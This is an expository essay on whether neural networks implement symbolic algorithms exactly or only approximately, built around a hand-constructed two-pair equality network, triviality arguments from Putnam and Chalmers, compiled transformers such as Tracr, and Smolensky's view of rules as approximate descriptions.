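# Exact and Approximate Implementation of Symbolic Algorithms by Neural Networks

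## What it is to implement an algorithm, and how a network can fall short

A neural network computes an answer by passing numbers through layers of simple units, while a symbolic algorithm goes through discrete steps, each of which follows a rule, as a schoolchild does in column addition. A network can produce the same outputs as an algorithm, such as the same sum or sorted list, but the agreement is often incomplete. The network may differ from the algorithm on a few inputs in a thousand, or match it on the kind of input used in training and go badly wrong on others. Philosophers of mind and researchers who analyze the internals of trained networks ask whether such a network implements the algorithm, meaning that it carries out the algorithm's steps and does not merely produce its outputs. They disagree about how close the match has to be, and over which inputs.

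### What a network computes

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* describes a network as units joined by connections. Each unit has a number, called its activation, and each connection has a positive or negative weight. The input units receive their activations from outside the network. Every other unit computes its activation by multiplying the activation of each unit that feeds it by the weight of the connection, adding the products, and applying a simple function to the sum. In a feed-forward network, activations pass only from the input units, through one or more layers of "hidden" units, to the output units.

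A common choice for the simple function is ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero: ReLU(n) = max(0, n). For example, a unit that receives two numbers through weights of 1 and −1 has an activation of 2 on 5 and 3. On 3 and 5 the weighted sum is −2, so its activation is 0. A second unit with the weights swapped gives 0 and 2. In both cases the two activations add up to 2, which is the size of the difference between the inputs.

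People usually train a network rather than choose its weights by hand. The training procedure shows the network many examples, compares its outputs with the desired ones, and adjusts every weight in the direction that reduces the error. This produces a long list of numbers with no accompanying explanation.

All of this arithmetic is continuous, so a small enough change in the input makes only a small change in the output. Nothing in the arithmetic marks where one symbol stops and the next begins. Someone has to choose a rule for reading the outputs as symbols, such as counting 0.01 as "yes" and 0 as "no".

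### Functions and procedures

"Algorithm" has no agreed formal definition. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) mention attempts to define it but deliberately leave the notion open. Their examples include Turing machines, Python programs and pseudocode. Here, a symbolic algorithm means a step-by-step procedure over discrete symbols or variables, such as column addition or a logic circuit.

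A mathematical function pairs each input with an output but, unlike an algorithm, does not specify how to get from one to the other. Sorting, for example, is a function that pairs the list 3, 1, 2 with the list 1, 2, 3. Bubble sort is one procedure for computing it. It compares the first two entries and swaps them if they are in the wrong order, does the same with the second and third, and continues to the end of the list, repeating the whole pass until no swaps are needed. Another procedure repeatedly finds the smallest remaining entry and adds it to a new list. The two procedures make different comparisons and have different intermediate results, but they always produce the same final list, so someone who sees only that list cannot tell which procedure produced it.

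In 1982, the vision scientist David Marr named the level of procedures the algorithmic level. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, place it between the level of individual weights and activations, which researchers can read off completely but which explain little to a human reader, and the level of the input-output function. The claim that a network implements bubble sort is about the middle level. Correct outputs are evidence for it, but for the claim to be true, something inside the network must also correspond to the comparisons and the swaps.

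### Why the question arose

In the 1980s this became a debate about the mind. The dominant view, which philosophers call classical, held that thinking resembles running a program on strings of symbols. Connectionists proposed to explain intellectual abilities with neural networks instead, which store information in their weights and have no apparent strings of symbols. In 1988 Fodor and Pylyshyn defended the classical view in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*. They argued that both camps accept mental states that represent things, but only the classical camp is committed to states built out of parts, somewhat as sentences are built out of words.

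*Connectionism and the language of thought* (1994) summarizes their challenge, which was a dilemma. If networks only associate unstructured items with one another, they will not account for much of cognition. If they process structured representations, they merely show how the brain implements the processes that symbolic theories already describe. In the second case the network is hardware, and a psychologist could ignore the neurons just as a programmer debugging a sorting routine ignores the transistors.

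Some connectionists were happy with that role. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls them implementational connectionists and contrasts them with radicals who wanted to drop symbolic processing from cognitive science altogether. But the hardware comparison depends on exact implementation. The programmer can forget about the transistors because they carry out the routine's steps without exception. If a network followed the symbolic rules only approximately, the rules would not explain some of its behavior, and a psychologist who wanted to explain that part would have to look at the network. Paul Smolensky based his position on this gap between rules and behavior, treating symbolic rules as approximate descriptions of what networks do.

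One test case was equality, the relation between two things that are the same. Around 2000, the psychologist Gary Marcus argued that standard feed-forward networks could not learn a general solution even to this problem. Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues (2020) returned to it in *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks*, this time encoding the objects as lists of random numbers. They trained a small ReLU network on pairs of these lists and tested it on new ones. After more than 1,000 examples, its accuracy was close to perfect. They concluded that networks like this had learned equality, "or at least how to simulate that relation with near perfect accuracy". This wording leaves open whether simulating equality almost perfectly is the same as having learned it.

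### The test network

A harder version of the task uses two pairs, and the subject judges whether they show the same relation. The right answer is "same" if the items match in both pairs or in neither, and "different" if they match in only one. David Premack introduced the task in 1983, and psychologists have since used it to study abstract thought in infants and animals.

An obvious symbolic algorithm solves the task, and Geiger, Harding and Icard draw it as a logic circuit with three identical gates. Each gate outputs 1 if its two inputs are equal and 0 otherwise. In the first step, one gate compares the members of the first pair while another compares the members of the second. In the second step, the third gate compares their outputs.

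The same paper gives a hand-built neural network for the task, small enough to check with a pencil. It has four input units, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output unit. This is the test network. Its first hidden layer consists of the difference-taking units described above, two for each pair. Write *a* for the size of the difference within the first pair and *b* for the size of the difference within the second. The second hidden layer computes *a* − *b* and *b* − *a*, each cut off at zero, along with *a* and *b* themselves. The output unit adds the first two and subtracts 0.99 times each of the others:

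output = ReLU(|*a* − *b*| − 0.99(*a* + *b*))

An output of zero means "same relation" and anything above zero means "different relation".

The 2025 paper gives the last two weights as +0.99, which must be a misprint. With a plus sign, the input (1, 0, 1, 0), where both pairs are unequal, would give 1.98 and count as "different". The earlier paper by Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues describes a larger network with the same design, and its formula has the minus sign.

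If the inputs are restricted to 0 and 1 there are sixteen of them, and they fall into four cases of four inputs each.

| Example input | First pair | Second pair | *a* | *b* | Sum before ReLU | Output | Circuit's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0, 0) | equal | equal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | same |
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | unequal | equal | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | different |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) | equal | unequal | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | different |
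| (1, 0, 0, 1) | unequal | unequal | 1 | 1 | −1.98 | 0 | same |

The network gives the correct output for every input of zeros and ones. Its intermediate steps also match the circuit's, given a rule for translating them. The first two hidden units are both zero exactly when the first pair is equal, so we can read that state as the first gate's 1 and every other state as its 0. The second pair works the same way. With this translation fixed, the match is exact, because the network and circuit agree on every input and every intermediate step in this domain. A match is approximate if it fails on some inputs or steps, or holds only within a margin of error.

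Now let the inputs be any numbers. If both pairs are equal the output is still zero, and if just one is unequal the output is a hundredth of its difference, which is above zero as it should be. Trouble can come only when both pairs are unequal. Say that *a* is the larger difference. The sum before the last ReLU is then

(*a* − *b*) − 0.99*a* − 0.99*b* = 0.01*a* − 1.99*b*

and this ought to be zero or less. It is positive whenever *a* is more than 199 times *b*. On the input (1000, 0, 1, 0) the differences are 1000 and 1, and the output is 10 − 1.99 = 8.01. The circuit's rule requires zero, since both pairs are unequal.

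This happens because the network passes on the size of the difference, so its last layer must handle whatever size it receives. In the circuit, by contrast, each gate outputs only yes or no, so after the first step a difference of 1000 is indistinguishable from a difference of 1.

A weight closer to 1 raises the critical ratio, from 199 at 0.99 to 1,999 at 0.999. For any finite list of inputs, some weight just below 1 gives the right answer on all of them, but no single weight works for all numbers. With a weight of exactly 1, the sum can never rise above zero, so the output means "same relation" for every input.

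This defect extends beyond a single design. For a single pair, Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues set the weights of a small network by hand so that it classifies two numbers as equal when their difference is below some margin. Narrowing the margin can remove any particular mistake, but some unequal pair falls within every margin above zero. They call the result "an arbitrarily good solution that is never perfect" and prove that a network of this type can do no better. Its outputs vary continuously, so if it classifies two equal numbers correctly, it also classifies some almost equal numbers as equal. The one exception is when a tie between the two classes counts as "equal", because the margin can then shrink to zero and the solution becomes perfect.

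The argument carries over to two pairs, where the rule about ties does not help. No network with a continuous output and a fixed cutoff can be right about two-pair equality for all real numbers. The right answer for (1, 0, 0, 0) is "different". If the output lies clearly on that side of the cutoff, it also does so for (1, 0, *d*, 0) when *d* is nonzero but small enough, even though both pairs are now unequal and the right answer is "same". Counting ties as "different" would allow the output for (1, 0, 0, 0) to lie exactly on the cutoff. But the output for (0, 0, 0, 0) would then have to lie clearly on the "same" side, and so would the output for (*d*, 0, 0, 0) for small nonzero *d*, where the right answer is "different".

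### Four kinds of shortfall

"The network only approximates the algorithm" can mean several things, and the test network helps to pull them apart.

The mildest shortfall is imprecision that a threshold can remove. If the first weight in the test network is 1.001 instead of 1, an equal pair of ones leaves a residue of 0.001 in the first hidden unit, and the output on (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1) is 0.00001 instead of zero. Read strictly, two of the sixteen answers are now wrong. Moving the cutoff from zero to 0.005 makes all sixteen right again, since the outputs that should be zero never exceed 0.00001 and the others never drop below 0.008. A similar tolerance corrects the reading of the hidden units. Digital electronics also depends on such tolerances. Voltages in a chip drift a little, but each gate treats anything near the high level as high, and most people would still say that the chip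 performs addition.

However, this remedy only works if there is a gap between the outputs that should be zero and those that should not, so that the cutoff can go there. Inputs of 0 and 1 leave such a gap, but fractional inputs fill it. For example, the input (0.3, 0, 0, 0) gives about 0.003, so the network correctly answers "different" with the old cutoff but wrongly answers "same" with the new one.

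No choice of cutoff, however, removes all the rare errors inside the domain. Let the domain be all numbers from 0 to 1, and use the original weights. The input (0.9, 0.1, 0.503, 0.5) has differences of 0.8 and 0.003, a ratio of about 267, and the network outputs 0.002 when it should output zero. To estimate how often such errors occur, suppose that each pair is equal on half of all trials and otherwise consists of two numbers drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. Both pairs are then unequal on a quarter of trials. The average difference is a third, and the chance that a difference falls below some small value is about twice that value. So the chance that *b* is less than a 199th of *a* is about 2 × (1/3) ÷ 199, or 0.34%. Doubling that to include the reverse case gives 0.67%, and a quarter of that is 0.17%, so the test network errs on about one trial in 600.

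All of those errors occur when both pairs are unequal, a pattern that the 99.83% score doesn't show. When Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues took a network trained on single pairs and applied it to two-pair problems, the problems with two unequal pairs were also the hardest. The resemblance may be a coincidence, since their objects were lists of 25 numbers and their weights came from training.

An error rate like 0.17% also depends as much on the inputs as on the network. If we draw the unequal second pairs from the range 0 to 0.001, every number is still between 0 and 1, so the inputs remain in the domain, and the weights are unchanged. Yet the network now errs on about 22% of trials, because differences in a ratio of more than 199 to 1 have become common. Machine-learning researchers call this kind of change a distribution shift, meaning that the inputs differ in kind or frequency from the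 training distribution, which is the range and frequency of inputs used to train the network. The test network was never trained, but changing its inputs has the same effect.

A network can also work correctly on one domain and fail outside it. Calculated in exact arithmetic, the test network makes no mistakes on whole numbers from 0 to 199. It gets all 1.6 billion such inputs right because no two differences among these numbers have a ratio greater than 199 to 1. If the range is extended to 200, the network gets 1,600 inputs wrong, or about one in a million, including (200, 0, 1, 0). A test on a few thousand inputs from this larger range would very probably find no mistakes. Mistakes become easy to find once the range extends to inputs like (1000, 0, 1, 0).

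Whether (200, 0, 1, 0) is a rare error inside the domain or a failure outside it depends on where somebody draws the boundary, since the network is the same either way. The algorithm does not always settle that. Taken literally, the circuit accepts only zeros and ones, so (1000, 0, 1, 0) is not an input to it. The network's output is a mistake only relative to a wider procedure, "compare whatever two things come in". For their own hand-built network, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues define the match strictly, for a triangle, a square and a pentagon, each encoded as a pair of numbers, and leave the translation undefined for any other numbers. That makes 81 possible inputs, and the match is exact on all of them. In the 2025 paper, Geiger, Harding and Icard say that the algorithm "is intended to be a general one, suitable for any instance" of the task. A general claim about the network is much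 stronger, and (1000, 0, 1, 0) refutes it if the match has to be exact.

In the last kind of shortfall, a system gives the right answer on every input in the domain but reaches it by different steps from the algorithm's. When the inputs are all 0s and 1s, a much simpler method solves the two-pair task. It adds the four numbers and answers "same" if the total is even. This works for all sixteen inputs without comparing any of the numbers. Another method compares the first number with the third and the second with the fourth, then compares the results. It is also right on all sixteen inputs, although it pairs the wrong numbers. Both methods can fail on larger numbers. The total of (2, 0, 0, 0) is even, but the right answer is "different". On (5, 5, 6, 7), the second method finds two unequal pairs and answers "same", but the right answer is "different" because the first pair is equal and the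 second is not.

So failure outside the domain can suggest that the network never followed the algorithm's steps inside the domain, but it doesn't prove this. The test network fails on (1000, 0, 1, 0) even though its builders designed it around the circuit's steps, and a system that uses other steps may not fail on any input. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a second circuit of that kind. One of its internal variables records whether the first pair is equal, but the output doesn't depend on it. Another variable computes the complete answer from all four inputs at once, and the output copies that answer.

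This circuit and the original give the same output on every input, but intervening on their internal variables distinguishes them. Flipping the original circuit's result for the first pair also flips its final answer, whereas flipping the variable that holds the same information in the second circuit leaves the answer unchanged. The test network behaves like the original circuit here. If we run it on (0, 0, 0, 0) but set its first two hidden units to the values they have for input (1, 0, 0, 0), the output changes from 0 to 0.01, which changes the answer from "same" to "different".

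We know which units to overwrite in the test network because its builders chose them. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) studies the more usual case, a ReLU network that learned the two-pair task from examples and was then given objects that were not in its training data. Inspecting its weights does not reveal which units, if any, hold the result for the first pair, so a researcher has to find a translation before running the same test. The choice of translation matters a great deal. As Geiger, Harding and Icard point out, a sufficiently roundabout translation turns even the circuit with the idle variable into the original one, though many people will feel strongly that the two do not follow the same algorithm.

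## The view that implementation must be exact

On the strictest view, a network implements an algorithm only if the two match without exception. Rescorla (2014), in *A Theory of Computational Implementation*, holds that a physical system implements a model if and only if the model describes it accurately. The system must reliably move from state to state as the model's instructions specify. If "accurately" allows no exceptions, a network that breaks the instructions once in 600 trials does not implement them. Much of the support for strict standards comes from the consequences of loose ones.

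### Rocks and walls

In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object implements every finite-state automaton. A finite-state automaton is a machine with a finite list of states and a table that gives the next state for each one. Putnam's example alternates between two states, A and B.

*Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) works through the construction for a rock. It divides the time from 12:00 to 12:07 into seven one-minute intervals. Putnam assumes that the rock's complete physical condition never repeats, because radiation from outside keeps altering it. "A" stands for all the conditions the rock passes through in the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes, and "B" stands for those of the other three. Under this translation the rock goes through the sequence ABABABA, as the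 table requires. Other groupings would give other automata.

John Searle made a similar claim in less detail, in 1990 and again in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992). His example was a wall that, under the right interpretation, runs the word processor WordStar. Both philosophers were attacking the idea that having a mind is a matter of running the right program. *Computation, implementation, cognition* (Shagrir 2012) explains that this idea risks becoming trivial if almost every physical system runs every program.

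Most defenders kept the idea of a mapping from physical states to computational ones and added restrictions. Chalmers's are the best known. He objected that the rock reproduces only a single run of the automaton. A system implements the rule "A leads to B" only if it would go into B however it got into A, including in situations that never occur. The rock fails this test because a small disturbance at 12:03 could have put it into a physical state that belongs to neither group. If the table also has states C and D, which this run never reaches, nothing in the rock corresponds to them.

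Chalmers then showed that these gaps are easy to fill. Suppose one part of the object, a clock, goes reliably through a sequence of states, and another part, a dial, stays wherever somebody sets it. The clock makes the transitions reliable, and unused dial settings supply states for the rest of the table. Any object with a clock and a dial therefore implements every automaton that takes no input.

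Automata with inputs are harder to implement trivially, but a record of all the inputs so far is enough. Chalmers compares a machine that outputs zero for every input with one that laboriously tests whether its input is prime and then outputs zero either way. The simple machine counts as an implementation of the complicated one if we add a dial and an input record to it.

Chalmers's solution was to use combinatorial-state automata. The state of such an automaton is a list of components, much as a computer's memory is a list of cells, and the table gives the next value of each component. A physical system implements the automaton only if each component has its own region of the system and every combination of component values leads to the right successor. A fake implementation now has to copy the entire previous state into every component. With three components, it triples in size at each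 step and reaches about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size after 100 steps. Chalmers thinks that even these impossibly large systems should not count as implementations, but he admits that his definition includes them. Sprevak (2012), in *Three challenges to Chalmers on computational implementation*, objects that the account does not block triviality.

The two-pair circuit fits this format, with one component for the result of each gate. On inputs of 0 and 1, the test network meets Chalmers's conditions. Its first two hidden units form one region and the next two form another. Each region has three possible states, because the pair may be equal or differ in either direction, and the output is right for all nine combinations. The roundabout translation from the circuit with the idle variable to the original circuit would require two components to share a region, which Chalmers's rule forbids,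 because it takes the first pair's result from one variable and the second pair's result from that same variable together with another.

That rule may be too strict. Chalmers himself mentions computers with virtual memory, which store the same item in different places at different times. Geiger, Harding and Icard report a similar difficulty with the network that learned the two-pair task. No set of its hidden units corresponded to a gate, and researchers found the circuit's structure only after rotating the coordinates they used to describe the hidden layer. But if any translation is allowed, the earlier problem of trivial implementation returns, and a theorem from 2025 extends it to neural networks.

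### Does triviality rule out errors?

None of this shows that a match must be free of errors. The rock's match has no errors during the seven minutes, and Chalmers's objection is about what the rock would have done under other conditions. He even leaves room for exceptions, writing that the right transition must follow in "all (or perhaps most)" situations.

Chalmers's own figures suggest that his account could allow some errors. *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (Chalmers 2012, written in 1993) considers an automaton with 1,000 components, each of which can take ten values. Its table has at least 10¹⁰⁰⁰ entries, and each entry specifies one of 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible results. The chance that an arbitrary system satisfies the whole table is less than one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ multiplied by itself 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times. If one entry in every hundred could be wrong, the odds against the system, written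 out, would still have about 99% as many zeros. A rock would still be excluded, because a nearly perfect match must cover nearly as many cases that never occurred as a perfect one.

So the triviality arguments support strict rules about translations and unrealized cases, but not zero tolerance for error. A defender of exactness can still object that any particular tolerance is arbitrary, such as allowing one wrong entry in a hundred but not one in ten. A stronger argument is that no tolerance is necessary, because there is always some algorithm that the network matches perfectly.

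### The patched algorithm

Geiger, Harding and Icard imagine a network that the two-pair circuit matches almost perfectly. The exception is one pair of unequal items, which puts the network into the state it normally has for equal items, so the network gives the wrong answer. A patched algorithm, identical to the circuit except that one gate makes the same mistake on the same pair, matches the network everywhere. By their definition, the network implements the patched algorithm and, strictly speaking, does not implement the original. Anyone who prefers the original needs a reason other than fit, such as its simplicity.

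For the test network we can write the patch down. On whole numbers from 0 to 200, the network goes wrong only when one difference is 200 and the other is 1, so the patch is a single clause: in that case, answer "different". For inputs of any size, the clause has to cover every case in which both pairs are unequal and one difference is more than 199 times the other. But once we write it that way, the rest of the circuit is redundant, and the whole algorithm shrinks to one rule:

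*Answer "different" if the larger difference is more than 199 times the smaller. Otherwise answer "same".*

If both pairs are equal, the differences are both zero, and zero is not more than 199 times zero. If only one pair is unequal, its difference is more than 199 times zero. The rule gives the network's answer in every case without testing whether two things are equal.

This patch changes the algorithm more than the one in the imagined example, where the repaired gate still outputs yes or no. Suppose the difference within each pair can be 0, 1 or 1000. The test network answers "same" only when the two differences are the same size, so the first step must pass on at least three distinct values, and a yes-or-no gate has only two. If the inputs can be any numbers, the first step must pass on the exact size of the difference, because for any two sizes there is some second pair for which the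 network gives different answers. An algorithm that matches the network exactly must then do nearly the same arithmetic as the network, rather than operate on a few discrete symbols.

Even this rule might need another patch on a real computer. The computer stores 0.99 only approximately, so its answer for a borderline input such as (199, 0, 1, 0) may depend on rounding.

For a large trained network, the patched algorithm could be as long as the list of weights. Every network implements the computation that its weights define, so pointing this out does not explain anything about a particular network. Defenders of exactness can accept this and say that whether a system implements a given algorithm is a matter of fact, while which true description is worth giving depends on what we want to explain. Geiger, Harding and Icard take roughly this position, since they keep a minimal definition of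 implementation and deny that every true claim of implementation is deeply explanatory. Chalmers also holds that implementation is objective even though one system implements many computations at once, as his desktop computer did when it ran a text editor and a clock. Shagrir argues that theories like Chalmers's still allow a single system to implement several different complex automata. An exact match therefore does not show that an algorithm is the only one a network implements.

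A more serious problem concerns mistakes. If the test network implements the ratio rule, its answer to (1000, 0, 1, 0) is correct by the only algorithm it has. The same is true of every network, however badly it performs, because its patched algorithm always includes its failures. Yet we ordinarily want to say that such a network gave the wrong answer because it mistook an unequal pair for an equal one. Geiger, Harding and Icard observe that this explanation seems to require giving priority to a description that fits less well. A strict theorist can still call the answer wrong by the standards of the task, but can't say that the network misapplied a procedure of its own.

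### Cutting the domain

Besides patching the algorithm, we can get a perfect match by shrinking the domain. If we remove 200 from the range of whole numbers, the test network's 1,600 errors disappear and it matches the original circuit exactly. In a wider range, we could exclude every input that the network gets wrong. If that is legitimate, "exact" is no stricter than "approximate", since any approximate match is exact on the inputs where it succeeds.

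Interventions offer some protection against this. Suppose the domain includes (1000, 0, 1000, 0) and (1, 0, 1, 0), which the network gets right, but excludes (1000, 0, 1, 0), which it gets wrong. We run the network on (1000, 0, 1000, 0), but set the two hidden units for the second pair to their values on (1, 0, 1, 0). The hidden units now represent a difference of 1000 for the first pair and 1 for the second, so the network makes the same error as on the excluded input, outputting 8.01 where the circuit requires zero. A domain passes this test only if it includes every combination of its first and second pairs.

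On a small enough domain, a network can match a circuit exactly even if it fails on other inputs. With final weights of exactly −1 instead of −0.99, the test network answers "same" to everything. If the inputs are restricted to the four lists of zeros and ones in which both pairs are equal, such as (0, 0, 1, 1), "same" is always right, and exchanging hidden states between these inputs never changes the answer that the circuit requires. The network therefore matches a circuit for telling "same" from "different" on this domain, although it can never answer "different".

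If the domain contains only one input, there is nothing to exchange. In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) defends a weaker form of Putnam's conclusion that applies to this case. He gives up the claim that every open physical system implements every automaton, but argues that, over a finite stretch of time, every such system implements the sequence of states an automaton goes through as it runs a particular program on a particular input. By this argument, a rock implements the algorithm on a single input as well as a neural network does.

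The exact view therefore needs a domain that does not depend on where the network succeeds. The algorithm can sometimes provide one. Chalmers requires something in the system to correspond to every state of the automaton and every entry in its table. This requirement disqualifies the network that always answers "same", because on its four inputs nothing corresponds to an unequal pair. It also works well for a circuit with sixteen possible inputs, but badly for column addition, which applies to numbers of any length, because no physical calculator has room for them all. Chalmers allows an exception for such cases, saying that for the purposes of cognitive science, a Turing machine with a tape of 10²⁰⁰ squares will do in place of one with an endless tape. That limit is reasonable, but it comes from the theorist's purposes and not from the algorithm.

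The designer of a manufactured device can set the limits within which it must be correct. Schweizer thinks there is an obvious and practically indispensable sense in which hardware that people have designed and built performs genuine computations. If a calculator's specification covers up to eight digits, only wrong answers within that limit count as faults, regardless of test results. A trained network has no comparable specification for its internal steps. The training distribution could serve as a substitute, but it may include inputs on which the network fails. For example, if we train a network on numbers drawn from 0 to 1, its domain includes the input (0.9, 0.1, 0.503, 0.5), which the test network gets wrong.

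*Computation in Context* (2024) takes a more flexible view of a related question. It holds that a system implements a computation only relative to a scheme for labelling its states, but that there can be non-arbitrary reasons to use one scheme over another. One could defend a choice of domain in the same way, by pointing to the setting in which people use the network or the question they are asking about it.

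For Geiger, Harding and Icard, that question is usually about new cases. They imagine a child who solves the two-pair task with shapes and faces and can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow. If the child follows the general algorithm, the task should be no harder with shapes and arrows. If the child fails, the researchers would conclude that the first test did not measure the general ability. The test network's success depends on how the arrows are coded. It always succeeds if the shapes and the arrows are both coded as 0 and 1. If the arrows are instead coded as 0.500 and 0.501, it classifies two different shapes and two different arrows as "different relation", because the difference between the shapes is 1,000 times the difference between the arrows.

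These replies fix the domain in advance, as the exact view requires, but not all of them use the same one. The test network implements the circuit if the domain is the circuit's own sixteen inputs, but not if it is every number from 0 to 1. The exact view also makes no allowance for rare failures. On whole numbers up to 200, errors on one input in a million rule out implementation, just as errors on half of them would.

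### Networks that are exact by construction

Some networks meet the exact standard on interesting domains, so the standard can't be rejected as unattainable. The test network needs only a small repair to meet it. It goes wrong on large numbers because it passes on the size of each difference, so we can add a layer that caps each difference at 1. For a difference *a*, this layer computes *a* − ReLU(*a* − 1), which is 0 when *a* is 0 and 1 when *a* is any larger whole number. The later layers then receive only zeros and ones, which they handle correctly. On (1000, 0, 1, 0), both differences become 1 and the output is correctly zero. In exact arithmetic, the repaired network matches the circuit on all whole numbers, an infinite domain that nobody chose by looking at the network's errors. It still fails on fractions, as any network with a continuous output and a fixed cutoff must.

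Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved a far more general result in *On the Computational Power of Neural Nets* (1995). They showed that a finite recurrent network can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a general-purpose computer, and that 886 units are enough for a universal one. The units in a recurrent network feed back into one another, so the network can run for many steps. In their networks, each unit adds up its weighted inputs and clips the total to between 0 and 1.

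The difficulty is fitting an unlimited tape into a fixed number of units. Siegelmann and Sontag treat the tape as two stacks of bits, one on each side of the machine's reading head, and store each stack as a single fraction. In base 4, a bit of 0 becomes the digit 1, and a bit of 1 becomes the digit 3, so the stack 1, 0, 1 is stored as 0.313, or 55/64. To read the top bit, the network multiplies the fraction by 4, subtracts 2 and clips the result to between 0 and 1. For 55/64, this gives 1.4375, which clips to 1. If the top bit is 0, the fraction is less than 1/2, so the same calculation gives a negative number, which clips to 0. To remove the top bit from 55/64, the network multiplies by 4 and subtracts the top digit, 3, which leaves 7/16, or 0.13 in base 4, representing the stack 0, 1.

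No fraction in this code lies between 1/2 and 3/4. This gap separates the two readings, just as the gap between outputs allowed a cutoff in the test network. But each additional bit in the stack takes two more binary digits, so an unlimited tape requires unlimited precision. The usual 64-bit number format keeps 53 significant binary digits, enough for a stack of about 26 bits. Beyond that, rounding loses the bits at the bottom of the stack. Kirchhoff, in *Author's Reply to Corey Maley*, makes the general point that a physical computer can only approximate a function whose definition requires infinitely precise numbers. The theorem is about ideal networks, and a real network matches the Turing machine only on runs that need no more precision than the network has.

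More recent constructions use transformers, the type of network behind current language models. In a transformer, attention layers let each position in a text collect information from other positions, and feed-forward layers process the result at each position. In 2023, David Lindner and colleagues presented Tracr, a compiler that turns short programs written in a language called RASP into transformer weights. Given a program that sorts a list, for example, Tracr produces, without training, a transformer that sorts lists. The user declares the vocabulary and maximum input length before the network runs, which fixes the domain. The compiler also assigns each program variable its own place in the network's internal state, so the translation between the two is known. Standard attention gives every position some weight, which introduces a small imprecision, but Tracr makes the unwanted contributions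 extremely small, and the match is exact once they are rounded away.

*ALTA* (2024), by Peter Shaw and colleagues, describes a later compiler that also handles loops. Its programs include algorithms for addition and for parity (whether a list contains an odd number of ones) that do not depend on input length.

These constructions show that a network using continuous arithmetic can follow a discrete procedure exactly, as long as the inputs are discrete and the numbers precise enough. Because the algorithms in these networks are known, researchers can also use them to test methods for finding algorithms inside other networks. Lindner and colleagues built Tracr partly for that purpose. If a method can't recover a program from weights compiled from it, the method is unlikely to be reliable on learned weights.

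Success on compiled weights is weaker evidence, because trained networks are organized differently. Geiger, Harding and Icard warn against expecting a trained network to look like their hand-built one, since training tends to spread each piece of information over many units that also carry other information. A method could work when every variable has its own place and fail when the variables overlap. Training also may not find suitable weights even when they exist. Shaw and colleagues studied cases in which their compiler could express an algorithm as a transformer, but a transformer trained on examples did not learn to match the algorithm's behavior.

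## The view that symbolic rules are approximate descriptions of network dynamics

A trained network, unlike one compiled by Tracr, has no program that its weights were chosen to match. Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, argued that symbolic rules usually only approximate how such networks behave. The rules predict what a network does under favorable conditions, but exact laws hold only for its individual units and connections.

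### Where the exact laws hold

Smolensky was writing about human intuition, in which he included all skilled behavior that doesn't involve consciously following rules, such as perception and fluent speech. Cognitive scientists had usually assumed that people follow rules in intuition too, but unconsciously, and that these rules use the same concepts as conscious thought. He proposed instead that a network produces intuition. The network's state is a list of numbers, one for each unit, and an equation containing the weights determines how those numbers change over time. A concept that people have a word for, such as coffee, corresponds to a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns.

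The conceptual level describes a system by whole concepts and rules, and the subconceptual level by the activity of individual units. The equation gives the effect of one unit on another. The effect of one pattern on another has to be derived from the equation, usually only approximately. Smolensky therefore hypothesized that complete, formal and precise descriptions of intuition are generally tractable only at the subconceptual level. A conceptual description will be incomplete, informal or approximate.

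He rejected the claim that good network models merely implement symbolic programs that already account for behavior completely and exactly. He thought that the ability of networks and ordinary computers to simulate each other did not support this claim, because when a computer simulates a network, the symbols in its program stand for activations and weights, not for coffee or cups. The dispute is about which level of description gives the exact account. He wrote that if it turned out to be the conceptual level, his research program would have suffered "a genuine defeat".

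An artificial network can be described exactly at the level of its units, because their arithmetic defines the network. The claim that no equally exact description exists in terms of concepts could be false of any given network. It is true of the test network once the inputs can be any numbers, because an exact law must then include the sizes of the differences and not just whether each pair is equal.

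However, Smolensky had in mind networks whose units have no meaning that a person would put into words, whereas the hidden units of the test network have plain meanings, such as the size of a difference.

### The comparison with mechanics

Smolensky compared the relation between network models and symbolic models to the relation between quantum and classical mechanics, a comparison that goes back to the psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland. In 1985 Donald Broadbent objected that their network model of memory concerned only how the brain implements memory, and so did not compete with other psychological theories. *Levels Indeed!*, their response, replied that the models did compete, and that levels can be related in more than one way. A program in a high-level language describes exactly what the compiled machine code will do, whereas Newtonian mechanics agrees with quantum theory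 over much of its range, and is easier to use there, but breaks down in some known situations. Rumelhart and McClelland suggested that symbolic theories of the mind might be like Newtonian mechanics.

Smolensky made it a research task to develop a theory of networks that explains when, in what respects and why the symbolic approximation is valid. We can give this explanation completely for the test network, because the weight of 0.99 in its last layer determines the ratio at which the circuit's rule begins to fail.

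Several commentaries published with the article attacked the comparison. Eric Dietrich and Chris Fields found it perplexing that one theory should explain the successes of another that it contradicts. They thought that if the two merely approximate each other, there is nothing left to dispute. They also argued that an exact conceptual description must be available. Given the exact equations for the units and a fixed translation from activity patterns to concepts, anyone with enough computing time could work out which concepts are active at every moment.

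That is true, but it produces a record of the concepts rather than a law about them. For every input to the test network, we can calculate whether each pair is equal and what the network will answer. But we can't work out the answer from which pairs are equal without going back to the sizes. The objection therefore doesn't refute Smolensky's claim, which was about formal principles at the conceptual level.

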